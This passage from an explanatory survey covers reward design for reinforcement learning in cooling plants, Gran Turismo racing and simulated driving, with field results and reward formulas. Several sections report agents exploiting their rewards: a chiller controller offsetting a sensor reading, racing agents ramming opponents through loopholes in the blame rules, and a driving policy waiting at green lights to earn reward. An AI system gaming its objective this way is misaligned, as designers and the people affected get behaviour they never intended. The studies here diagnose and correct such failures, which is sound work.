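Tests in a simulated house show how much can depend on that rate. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, compared reinforcement learning with *model predictive control* (MPC), which uses an explicit model of the building to plan ahead and replans at every step. In their units, a penalty weight of 0.1 makes a house that is 1°C too cold all day as bad as using an extra 9.6 kWh. Energy use changed most for weights between about 0.05 and 0.4, which equate the same cold day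 with 4.8 to 38 kWh, and few owners could say where in that range their preference lies. At the lowest weights, the best policy was never to heat. A review they cite found 68 reward structures across 79 studies in which designers had chosen the weights by trial.

They also tried a strict limit of zero violations. The table gives averages over three two-week tests, with violations measured in degrees times hours:

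| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violations (°C × hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, penalty weight of 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC, limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| Reinforcement learning (SAC), penalty weight of 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (SAC), limit | 2.81 | 7.5 |

With the limit, the learner used more energy than the conventional controller. The house sometimes started outside the comfort range, so no policy could avoid every violation, and the multiplier in the Lagrangian method rose to its maximum of 100 in every run. The designers had chosen that maximum, which then acted as the penalty weight. Specifying a limit therefore saves the expert from choosing a penalty weight only if the system can meet the limit. BCOOLER instead returns control to the old rules when no candidate passes the filter.

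### Three months of alternating days

At each site, BCOOLER and Trane's rules controlled the plant on alternate days for three months. The team removed the first two hours after each handover, grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and building load, and compared the two controllers only within the same group. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13% less at the other.

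Part of the saving came from running the towers harder so that the chillers could do less. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads, probably because there are fewer ways to run a plant near full capacity. The tests took place between the hot and cool seasons, so the figures may not hold for a whole year.

BCOOLER kept to the measurement limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Both sometimes broke limits that were too tight. The facility managers had never had to state their requirements as inequalities, and their first list often constrained BCOOLER more than they intended. Some limits contradicted one another and left no permitted action. Others blocked sensible actions that the old rules took and BCOOLER would also have chosen. The engineers found these cases by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and loosened the limits by hand with Trane's help.

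The old rules also served as a fallback. An operator had to switch BCOOLER on, and control returned to the rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or produced no action. Either company could also switch it off.

One of BCOOLER's improvements shows that a temperature limit is only as accurate as the sensor used to check it. The sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the shared pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave a reading of 45°F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues describe this as correcting for poor calibration. That is right if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one, but if the pipe's sensor was reading too low, the water was warmer than the managers wanted and BCOOLER could not have detected this.

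The alternating days make this a fairly strong test, but it covers only two sites, and Trane, a partner in the project, supplied the baseline. Engineers had already tuned the old rules before the tests, so savings might be larger at an average plant. The energy total covers the chiller plant but not the fans inside the buildings, which may use more energy when the water is warmer. The team also had no time to test versions without individual pieces of expert knowledge, so nobody knows which pieces produced the savings.

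### Later trials in buildings and data centres

BCOOLER grew out of a system for Google's data centres. A 2016 report credited neural network recommendations with cutting cooling energy there by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes critics' objections that the claim was not peer reviewed and that others could not reproduce it.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They controlled the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. They trained the policy entirely on the logs of the existing PID controllers, the kind of data that Luo and Paduraru's team discarded. To make up for the logs' lack of variety, they built the layout of sensors and cooling units into the model and kept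 the policy close to the logged actions.

Zhan and Zhu's team did use penalties. The reward subtracts the cube of each fan's speed, because fan power grows with the cube, and a smaller amount for how far each cold-water valve is open. For each temperature T with a threshold ρ, it also subtracts a weighted ln(1 + e^(T − ρ)). Before weighting, this penalty is 0.05 at three degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 3.05 at three degrees above, so the reward is higher when temperatures stay well below their thresholds. On-site engineers also advised limiting the temperature of the air leaving each unit. The team observed no temperature violations, so penalties can keep a system within its limits when their weights are suitable.

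The reported saving of 14% to 21% is less certain. It is based on the electricity the air-cooling units used relative to the servers, and leaves out the chillers that supply the cold water. The policy slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly wider, which may have shifted some of the cooling work to the chillers. The highest figures, 20% and 21%, also come from comparing a few days in October and November with several hours of PID control in May. A company involved in the project helped to fund it.

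Energy savings are often measured within too narrow a boundary. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulated a building in which an advanced controller ran one quarter of the floor area. The controller cut that area's heating bill by $1.83, or 18%. But the cooler rooms drew heat from neighbouring rooms, raising the heating bill there by $1.21, so the building saved only $0.62.

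In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers and judged that 71% used test methods that could give unreliable estimates. In commercial buildings, reported energy savings averaged 27% when tests covered only part of the building and 13% when they covered all of it. Tests that passed all the review's checks averaged 15%. BCOOLER's savings are close to that, so they are believable but not exceptional. Most of this evidence concerns model predictive control, since only 11 of the commercial papers tested reinforcement learning.

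Reinforcement learning may not save more than model predictive control (MPC). *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested both in an occupied house. According to Liebeskind and colleagues, MPC saved 18.1% and reinforcement learning 20.9%, with overlapping confidence intervals. In data centres, companies are still running trials. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a system that predicts the thermal state of servers and adjusts the cooling. Testing is due to start in July 2026.

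Only 13 of the 104 papers in the review discuss the costs of installing and maintaining these systems, so it is mostly unknown whether such savings cover the cost of the experts' time. Luo and colleagues consider the experts' work an obstacle to wider use, since each new building currently needs its own engineering, modelling and problem definition. The second site went faster in one respect, because the team could reuse its checklist of data faults from the first.

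## Sportsmanship in simulated car racing

The managers of the cooling plants struggled to write their requirements as inequalities but succeeded after some corrections. Nobody has written such exact rules for fair conduct in motor racing, where experienced judges decide case by case. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes training a policy to race fairly without an exact definition of fairness. The resulting program, Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), drives in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic racing game for the PlayStation 4. Its developers at Sony AI, a Sony research company, wanted it to beat the world's best players without breaking the sport's etiquette.

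Ten times a second, the policy receives data on its own car, roughly the next six seconds of track, and the position, velocity and acceleration of nearby cars. It then sets the steering and a combined throttle and brake. Getting the policy to drive fast was fairly easy. After a day or two of training alone on the track, it was faster than 95% of the players in a reference dataset, and it later beat three top drivers in time trials. Getting it to behave well around other cars was harder.

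### How stewards decide who is at fault

The judges, called stewards, review each incident and decide which driver, if any, deserves a penalty. In Gran Turismo, a penalised car has to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones. Stewards usually accept a little accidental contact. For anything more, they consider the context, including how the contact affected the cars immediately afterwards. They can also blame nobody. Rules posted on The SimGrid, a site for online racing, define a "racing incident" as one where no single driver is mainly at fault.

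Formula 1 has put more of its sportsmanship norms in writing than most racing series. Its governing body, the FIA (2022), issued driving guidelines after drivers asked which factors stewards consider. RACER's *FIA makes F1 driving standards and penalty guidelines public* (2025) describes separate 13-page penalty guidelines that cover about 100 kinds of incident. For example, if an overtaking driver has earned priority in a corner, the defending driver must avoid a collision. But the FIA (2025) heads its driving standards "These are GUIDELINES and NOT REGULATIONS" and adds that many incidents require subjective judgement.

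### The reward, term by term

GT Sophy's reward is a weighted sum of the terms below, with weights that the team tuned by hand for each track. A prime marks the value after the step. The car's distance along the centre line is l metres, and its speed is v km/h. The running totals of time spent off course and against a wall are o and w. For each tyre, ρ and θ are the sizes of the slip ratio and slip angle. For opponent i, Lᵢ is the distance from GT Sophy's car (positive if the opponent is ahead), and dᵢ is the size of the difference between the two cars' velocities.

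| Term | Value at each step |
|---|---|
| Course progress | l′ − l, or 0 while off course |
| Off course | −(o′ − o)v′², or −(o′ − o)v′ on the Sarthe track |
| Wall contact | −(w′ − w)v′² |
| Tyre slip (not on Sarthe) | −Σ min(ρ′, 1)θ′ over the four tyres |
| Passing | Σ (Lᵢ − L′ᵢ) over nearby opponents |
| Any collision | −1 if the car touches another car |
| Rear-end collision | −Σ (d′ᵢ)² over opponents ahead that the car touches |
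| Unsporting collision (Sarthe only) | −1 if the contact meets the conditions below |

The team added the passing term because a policy trained on progress alone learned to follow a fast opponent and collect its reward without risking a crash. The term covers opponents up to 20 metres behind and 40 metres ahead. Closing a gap from 10 metres to 7 earns 3 points before weighting, and letting it grow back to 10 loses 3, so the policy gains nothing by dropping back and passing again, unlike the toy bicycle that earned a bonus for going back and forth.

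The rear-end term grows with the square of the speed difference, so a collision at four times the speed difference brings sixteen times the penalty. The unsporting term applies if GT Sophy hits an opponent from behind or from the side on a straight. It also applies to any collision in a curve, unless an opponent ran into GT Sophy from behind. The team wrote this term for Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h, because raising the any-collision penalty there made the policy very timid.

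The later paper *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same reward and reports weights of 1 for progress, 3 for gaining on an opponent and 6 for the contact penalty. If progress is measured in metres, a car at 180 km/h earns 5 points per step. It loses 6 points for each step in contact with another car, before any further penalty for the speed difference.

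### Contact without blame

The game flags contact between two cars but doesn't indicate whether GT Sophy or the other car caused it. The simplest penalty applies in either case, which discourages racing, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an overtaking attempt is worth 60 points, one attempt in five ends in contact, and the other driver causes half of those contacts. With a penalty of 400 for any contact, an attempt is worth 60 − 80 = −20 points on average, so the best policy never tries to overtake. If the penalty covers only the contacts that the policy causes, an attempt is worth 60 − 40 = 20 points on average.

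Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that in early tests, agents penalized for every collision sometimes braked needlessly near other cars or gave way to them. When the team then trained an agent with a very large penalty, it pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone to pass, and drove on alone.

Penalising only the collisions that GT Sophy causes requires a program that can assign blame. Wurman and Barrett's team considered training a classifier for this but had too few labelled collisions, so they wrote rules by hand, based on the data they had and on conversations with stewards. Every version left loopholes that let the agent hit opponents without a penalty. As the team tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive.

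Each exemption for innocent contact also covers some contact that the program wrongly classifies as innocent, and training favours contact that is useful and goes unpenalised. For example, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for road driving, does not blame a car for being hit from behind unless it was changing lanes. A racing policy trained with such a rule could hold its position by braking in front of faster cars.

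Human players exploit loopholes too. The racing site OverTake reports that competitors in a Gran Turismo event found a way to slide along a wall at full speed without a penalty. They let another car bump them before the corner, so the game's automatic penalty system treated the wall contact as accidental.

Formal definitions can also assign fault to the wrong driver. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) expresses two racing rules as logical conditions for a system that plans a car's moves. One rule allows a defending driver only one sideways move to block an attacker. The definition counts a defender as blocking whenever it is ahead of the attacker and their sideways positions overlap. The defender breaks the rule if it starts blocking, stops, and starts again. But an attacker who weaves behind a defender driving in a straight line produces the same sequence, so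 the defender counts as breaking the rule. Huang and colleagues regard enforcing fairness across varied racing situations as an open research question.

### A week to redesign the reward

GT Sophy first raced top players in public on 2 July 2021. Just over a week earlier, the team tested its latest agents against some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked them aggressively when they tried to pass. The testers warned that officials would throw such agents out of the event.

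According to Sony AI, the main change that week was to combine the two approaches. A small penalty for any collision closed the loopholes, and the rear-end and unsporting terms added larger penalties for the clearest offences. The team trained a new batch of agents with this reward and selected the best after further tests.

The small general penalty did not bring back the extreme caution of the early tests. The team credits larger networks, better training and more precise data on nearby cars, which had made the agents better at driving close to others and so gave them less reason to keep away. It also credits its choice of better opponents for training.

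### Losing in July, winning in October

In each race, four copies of GT Sophy competed against four of the world's best players. The humans won the July event by 86 points to 70, although GT Sophy came first in two of the three races. Its cars received two collision penalties and one warning, and the humans received one collision penalty.

GT Sophy lost mainly at Sarthe, where it was again too cautious. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces this caution to causes outside the reward. The agent slowed for cars 40 to 80 metres ahead, which were too far away to pose a danger. It had seldom met that situation in training, and it relied too much on an input that showed only whether any car was within 75 metres. On the last lap, it braked and let a human driver pass. Its training opponents had been too slow to catch up once they fell behind, so it had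 little practice at defending its position.

The team removed the misleading input, added training scenarios at those distances and trained against stronger opponents. It also added a test to reject policies that braked when a rival tried to pass. In the rematch on 21 October, GT Sophy won 104 points to 52 and took the top two places in every race.

GT Sophy's conduct did not improve as clearly as its score. At Sarthe alone, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. These counts are too small for a firm comparison, but they show that the final reward did not eliminate offences.

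### What the terms and opponents contributed

Wurman and Barrett's team retrained GT Sophy without parts of its reward. Without the off-course penalty, its lap time on the Maggiore track rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, and the share of laps within the track limits fell from 98% to 90%. Removing the passing reward lowered its average team score from 19.7 to 14.9 in races where a score of 19.5 meant a tie.

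To test the collision penalties, the team raced the altered agents against the October version at Sarthe and counted "questionable collisions", a rough indication of possible penalties. Removing the any-collision term made the agents notably more aggressive, as did removing all the collision terms. Stewards and test drivers judged both altered versions much too unsporting.

Changing only the training opponents also changed the agents' conduct. The team trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers scored moderately and caused many collisions, probably because those drivers behaved too much alike. Agents that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became less competitive. Agents that trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents had the best scores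 and conduct. The same reward can therefore produce agents that are too aggressive or too timid, depending on their training opponents, so the choice of opponents is effectively part of the specification.

### People as the final test

No formula decided which policy was sporting enough to race. Training produced thousands of saved policies, which the team narrowed down in stages:

1. A program kept the policies with the best trade-offs between lap time, leaving the track and collisions.
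2. The remaining policies drove a set of test scenarios, such as race starts and overtaking on a straight.
3. A committee reviewed the scores, plots and videos and chose a small group.
4. These policies raced one another, and the committee chose again.
5. The finalists raced test drivers at Polyphony Digital, whose subjective reports counted in the final decision.

The team tried many versions of the reward for the crowded start at Sarthe before the test drivers accepted one. In the October race, GT Sophy used the policy trained with that reward for the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. The copy that started in first place still collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to last, but it won the race.

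Human review has a large advantage as a test of a specification because the reviewers' judgement is not part of the reward, so training cannot exploit it directly. The drivers who tested the agents before the July event recognised ramming that the penalty rules had missed. But review covers only the races that people watch, and a clean test race is evidence only about similar races. A network verifier can prove that the Turtlebot never makes a certain turn, because that rule is exact, but there is no exact property to check for "races fairly".

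People also disagree about what counts as good sportsmanship. GTPlanet's *Competitors and Viewers Criticize Stewarding at FIA GT Championship's Nurburgring World Tour* reports complaints about the stewards' decisions at a major Gran Turismo event. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian et al., 2025) measured disagreement in a related task. Ten people familiar with the game compared pairs of agents and chose the one that better combined winning with good sportsmanship, and they agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. Stewards might agree more often, since they have more training and judge single incidents, but a specification cannot match human judgement more closely than the humans match one another.

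### From champion to product

Sony AI released GT Sophy to players of Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023. By March 2025, it could drive well over 500 cars, and version 3.0 followed in December 2025. In its retrospective, *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), Sony AI describes sportsmanship as the project's hardest problem. The aim has shifted from beating champions to giving players of all levels an enjoyable race. Sony AI says it trained later versions to be more sporting but gives no figures for their conduct.

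The newer reward that Ma and Subramanian's team describe still has a constant penalty for any collision, along with a more complex term that tries to determine fault and, if GT Sophy is to blame, penalises the squared difference in velocity. The reward also discourages frequent changes of steering direction, much like the Turtlebot's rule against turning back and forth.

Researchers still lack a good automatic measure of sportsmanship. Lee and colleagues used total time in contact with other cars, but this includes contact that an opponent causes and misses a dangerous block if the other driver brakes in time. At Sarthe, their agent, which drives from camera images, won by larger margins than a human champion in most races but spent more time in contact.

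Ma and Subramanian's team used similar limits on contact and time off the track, but had language models write the rewards. The system trained agents with these rewards and revised the rewards over four rounds. The final agents stayed within the limits in all ten runs when a person watched the best agent after each round and commented on its driving, but in only three of ten when a language model supplied the comments.

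## Detailed and simple rewards for automated driving

GT Sophy's developers tuned an eight-term reward by hand, and researchers who train cars for ordinary roads have mostly worked the same way. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists reward terms for reaching the goal, finishing quickly, avoiding collisions, braking gently and keeping the steering steady. The reward in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) adds up about ten terms, with weights from 1 for a deviation in speed to 500 for a collision.

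Driving is also one of the few fields where researchers have directly compared detailed and simple rewards by training the same kind of policy with each. The detailed reward did better than the simple one with small training batches but far worse with larger ones.

### Requirements in order of rank

The argument for structured rewards starts with the number of requirements a driver has to meet. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) lists seven for a car on a walled track. The car must never hit a wall, and it must complete a lap within a time limit. It should also stay near the centre, keep above a minimum speed and below a maximum, steer gently and change its controls smoothly. These requirements can conflict. For example, a car that always stays above the minimum speed and never steers sharply will hit the wall in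 a tight bend.

Their method sorts the requirements into three ranks (safety, then target, then comfort) and builds the reward from the ranking, so the expert has no weights to choose. Each requirement φ gets a score r(φ, s) between 0 and 1 in each state s. A safety score is either 1 or 0. The other scores are 1 when the requirement is met and fall gradually to 0 at the worst possible violation. The scores combine into a potential:

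Ψ(s) = Σ r(φ, s) × (product of the scores of all requirements ranked above φ).

For the car on the track, let S be the safety score, L the fraction of the lap completed and C the sum of the five comfort scores. The potential is then

Ψ = S + S × L + S × L × C.

Suppose the car has driven 40% of a lap without touching a wall, and its comfort scores add up to 4. Its potential is 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 × 4 = 3. If it touches a wall, S and the whole potential become 0, however smoothly the car was driving. At 10% of the lap, the same comfort scores add 0.4 instead of 1.6. The ranking of target over comfort is not strict, though. A car at 60% of the lap with comfort scores totalling 2 has a potential of 2.8, less than the smoother car has at 40%.

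The reward at each step is the change in potential, plus 1 if the car has reached its target. Berducci and colleagues cite the shaping theorem to show that adding the change in potential leaves the best policy unchanged. But comfort appears only in the potential, so if the theorem applied fully, the comfort requirements could not affect which policy is best. The proof assumes no discounting, but the team trained with γ = 0.99. With discounting, the potentials do not cancel completely, and every state along the way contributes 1% of its potential to the return. This small leftover reward may partly explain why the comfort requirements influenced the trained policies.

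The team compared the method with three kinds of alternative on five simulated tasks. The table gives the share of test runs that were safe and reached the target:

| Task | Experts' hand-made reward | Weighted sum, safety heaviest | Temporal logic score | Ranked requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 74% | 75% | 32% | 73% |
| Following another car | 97% | 81% | 12% | 99% |
| Moon landing with an obstacle | 72% | 91% | 0% | 91% |
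| Two-legged walker, flat ground | 99% | 43% | 45% | 96% |
| Two-legged walker, rough ground | 29% | 3% | 0% | 85% |

Ranking the requirements brought no advantage when the car drove alone, but the ranked reward was the only one that did not do badly on any task.

Adding the comfort requirements to the driving task raised the share of steps with smooth control from 32% to 70%, and the share below the maximum speed from 36% to 99%. But the share above the minimum speed fell from 89% to 48%. All five comfort requirements have the same rank, so the method provides no way to prioritize one over another. The team also ran its policies on model racing cars, which lapped a track and followed another car, but published this as a demonstration without measurements.

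### Rewards that prefer a crash

Putting safety first may seem too obvious to need a method, but most published driving rewards did not manage it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers and examined ten of them closely, usually with help from the people who wrote them. They proposed eight checks. Failing any of these four means that the reward has a fault:

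1. The reward contains hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged.
2. It ranks one drive above another when people would agree on the opposite.
3. It accepts more risk than people would.
4. Trained policies show a bad habit that the reward encourages.

The other four are warnings: the reward leaves out an outcome that matters, it counts an outcome twice, the designers tuned it by trial and error until the policy behaved well, or its published description is incomplete.

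Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used hints, such as rewards for staying in the middle of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. Knox and colleagues examined eight of those 13 closely, and none of the eight separated the hints from the goal. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

The check on rankings compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. One of the rewards came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, an open-source simulator of town traffic:

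r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo.

Here Δd is the progress in metres, Δv the change in speed in km/h, and Δc the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the pavement and the opposite lane. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, swerves out of its lane and wrecks itself at the halfway point earns

500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 − 2 = 501.

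The parked car earns 0, so the crash scores far higher under this reward. Knox and colleagues could make this calculation for nine rewards, and seven had the same fault. Policies trained with these rewards did not necessarily crash, because a successful trip earned even more (1,003 in this case).

The remaining two rewards preferred the parked car to the crash but accepted very high risks. With a reward for crossing junctions, a crash halfway earned −10.1, staying put earned −1 and a successful crossing earned 0.8. If p is the chance of success, driving and staying put are equally good when

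0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 0.835. The best policy would therefore drive even if almost one crossing in six ended in a crash. The most cautious of the nine rewards would accept about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often.

Designers set lenient crash penalties because a policy crashes constantly early in training, and a realistic penalty would teach it not to drive at all, so it would never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy gets better.

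### Waiting for the next red light

Roach, a popular learned planner for CARLA, uses a detailed reward modelled on one of those that failed the parked-car check (599 for the crash, 25 for staying put). Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PlanRL*, give the formulas for a reward of this type. At each step, the car earns

1 − |v − v*| / 6,

where v is its speed in metres per second and v* is a desired speed. Hand-written rules calculate v* from the traffic lights, stop signs, vehicles and pedestrians nearby. The car loses half a point per metre of distance from the centre of its route, and one point per radian of error in its heading. It also loses 0.1 for an abrupt change of steering. A collision ends the episode with a penalty of 1 + v.

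A loophole in the speed term lets a car earn reward without moving. At a red light the desired speed is 0, so a stationary car earns the full point at every step. Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 10, and the desired speed at green is 6 m/s. A car that never moves earns 0 at green but still gets 75% of the maximum speed reward, with no risk of hitting anything.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, observed this behaviour when they trained Roach. After about 2 million steps of experience, one policy waited at a green light for it to turn red again. In many training runs the behaviour later disappeared, but a finished policy still slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, which gave the light more time to change.

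### Progress multiplied by penalties

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum of terms with a single source of reward, the percentage of the route completed:

rₜ = RCₜ × (product of the soft penalties pₜ) − T.

RCₜ is the percentage completed during the step. Each soft penalty is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for this progress:

| Behaviour | Factor |
|---|---|
| On the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
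| Off the centre of the lane | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| On course for a collision within one second | 0.5 |
| Exceeding n of six comfort limits | 1 − 0.5 × n/6 |

The episode ends when the car commits a serious fault: colliding, leaving the road, running a red light or a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, or standing still for more than 90 seconds. The final penalty T is 1 for collisions and running red lights, and 0 for the other faults.

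Take a 1 km route and the training rate of ten steps per second. A car driving at 36 km/h covers 1 metre per step, so RCₜ is 0.1. If the speed limit is 30 km/h, the car is 6 km/h too fast, and its speeding factor is 0.25. Suppose it is also a quarter of the way from the lane's centre to the marking, for a factor of 0.75, and exceeds three comfort limits, for another 0.75. Its reward is

0.1 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.014.

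At exactly 30 km/h, the car would cover only 0.83 metres in the step but receive a reward of 0.047, more than three times the 0.014 it receives at 36 km/h. If it hits another car during the step at 36 km/h, it receives 0.014 − 1 = −0.986 and also loses all the reward it could have received on the rest of the route.

The penalties for discomfort and near collisions last 500 steps, or 50 seconds. At 36 km/h the car covers half the route in that time, so a single near collision can reduce its total by up to 25 points.

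Because the penalties multiply the progress, a stationary car earns nothing, however well it is positioned. Similarly, comfort adds nothing in the hierarchical method until the car has made some progress. Roach instead adds its terms together, so each one counts regardless of the others' values.

The design follows three principles:

- The total reward is finite. A route has only 100 percentage points, so waiting at a light cannot earn extra.
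- The reward specifies what to do and leaves out how to do it. In particular, no rule-based planner calculates a desired speed.
- The best policy for the reward is also the best policy for the benchmark's own score.

### Which reward survives larger batches

The team tested both rewards on longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes between 1 and 2 km long. Each route contains 5 to 21 dangerous situations, and other traffic can reach 80 km/h. The *driving score* is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. Both policies trained with PPO, and the researchers changed the batch size, which is the number of simulated steps behind each adjustment of the network. These are average driving scores over five training runs:

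| Reward | Batch size 256 | Batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (detailed) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (simple) | 21 | 38 |

The hints in Roach's reward helped at the usual batch size, but at the larger one the policy learned to stand still on many routes. Standing still avoids all penalties for position and heading and loses only the speed reward. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches average out the random variation that would otherwise move a policy out of such a local optimum.

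Another possible explanation is that the Roach policy needed more training time. The team enlarged the batches by collecting four times as much driving before each round of updates, which left only a quarter as many updates in the total of about 10 million steps. By the end of training, the Roach policy had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer. Still, the policy trained with the simple reward improved with the same number of updates.

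Batch size matters because large batches allow many simulators to run in parallel. With the simple reward, the team increased training from 10 million to 300 million steps, which took a week on eight GPUs with batches of 16,384. The driving score rose from 31 to 64. Roach scored 22 with its original training settings, and a reproduction of Think2Drive, another planner with a detailed reward, scored 7.

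These gaps cannot be attributed to the reward alone. Better training settings had already raised Roach from 22 to 34, and the final CaRL policy had a view of 78 metres ahead instead of 30. The experiments show that detailed hints in the reward can make training with large batches fail. But the team did not train a policy with Roach's reward for 300 million steps, so it is unclear how well that reward would have done with equal resources and careful tuning.

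The failures on the road are clearer evidence that hints can cap performance. Roach's training ends an episode when the car is more than 3.5 metres from a lane that a route planner chose in advance. The car therefore has to change lanes at fixed places even if another vehicle is in the way, which often caused collisions.

Relaxing that limit was not enough, because the policy's input image still showed the planned lane and the policy kept following it. Jaeger's team then hid the plan everywhere except at junctions and widened the view. With 10 million training steps, the rate of collisions with vehicles fell from 1.41 to 0.91, but the car took more wrong turns, and average route completion dropped from 94% to 63%. The long training run raised completion to 82%. Seeing the plan had helped the policy when it had little training, and hiding it was worthwhile only after much more.

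### How much expertise remains

CaRL's reward is simpler than Roach's, but it still contains five soft penalties and six rules for ending an episode, all of which came from people who know how cars should behave. The penalty for leaving the centre of the lane resembles the hints that Knox and colleagues criticised. Jaeger's team included it because the policy otherwise ignored lanes. In a second simulator, nuPlan, they had to allow half a metre of deviation because a car sometimes needs to move over for parked vehicles.

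The reward would also fail the parked-car check, because an otherwise faultless drive that ends in a crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while staying parked earns 0. The team kept the penalty T small so that a beginner policy would not lose points by starting to drive. Because a successful trip earns 100, a capable policy still has a strong reason to avoid crashes, but the reward does not reflect how much risk people would accept.

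Learning also did not beat hand-written rules in CARLA. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, scored 73 and completed every route. It had an unusual advantage because it received the type and settings of each upcoming dangerous situation from the simulator, and it had special rules for some of them. It also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h to CaRL's 16.4. PlanT, a network trained to imitate PDM-Lite, scored 62, only two points below CaRL.

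The nuPlan simulator starts from recordings of real traffic and runs for 15 seconds. Its score combines progress, distance from danger, speed and comfort, and a serious fault reduces it to zero. The other cars either replay the recording or react to the car in front:

| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 |
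| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL with a reward tuned to the score | 93.9 | 93.1 |

Even the standard CaRL entry needed a change to its reward. Cars that finished early could earn no further reward, so policies drove aggressively and did less to avoid collisions. The team added a bonus for every step without a serious fault and gave it 60% of the total weight.

The tuned version is harder to reconcile with the argument for a single reward. Its reward is a sum of progress, time to collision, speed and comfort, weighted 5:5:4:2 as in the benchmark's score, and it was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. It also had twice as much training, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement. In CARLA, preliminary tests with this reward gave worse results because standing still satisfied three of the four terms. A nuPlan car starts at the speed of the recorded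 human driver, so it cannot learn to stand still as easily. Whether a summed reward disrupts training therefore depends partly on how episodes begin.

### Evidence from 2026

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested a minimal reward, with terms only for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The resulting policy scored 67.2 on the same nuPlan test with reactive traffic, compared with 90.6 for CaRL. Its comfort score was 39, compared with 89 for CaRL. The two policies were trained in different simulators, so the reward is not the only difference, but CaRL's expert penalties probably account for much of the gap in comfort.

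Results from the same benchmark suggest that more training is not enough on its own. Researchers trained policies for 100 billion steps with the minimal reward and with a richer one that also covered comfort and lane position. In each case, one policy controlled all the cars during training. Both policies learned to avoid collisions with copies of themselves but collided far more often with cars that followed a simple rule, and the gap was larger for the richer reward. As with GT Sophy, the choice of training opponents mattered as much as the reward. The best performer in most tests was a hybrid that used hand-written rules in routine traffic and switched to the learned policy when the rules found no acceptable move.

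The benchmark also shows that following the lane and checking for collisions is enough for a high score on the nuPlan test, so CaRL's results on that test are weak evidence of skill in difficult traffic.

Two further studies favour more detailed rewards. Lim and colleagues kept a Roach-style reward but had the policy choose an acceleration and a sideways position, which a conventional planner turned into a smooth path. On two older CARLA benchmarks, they report driving scores 5% and 11% higher than earlier learned planners, including the released version of CaRL. They acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, and the new planner may explain the gain better than the reward does.

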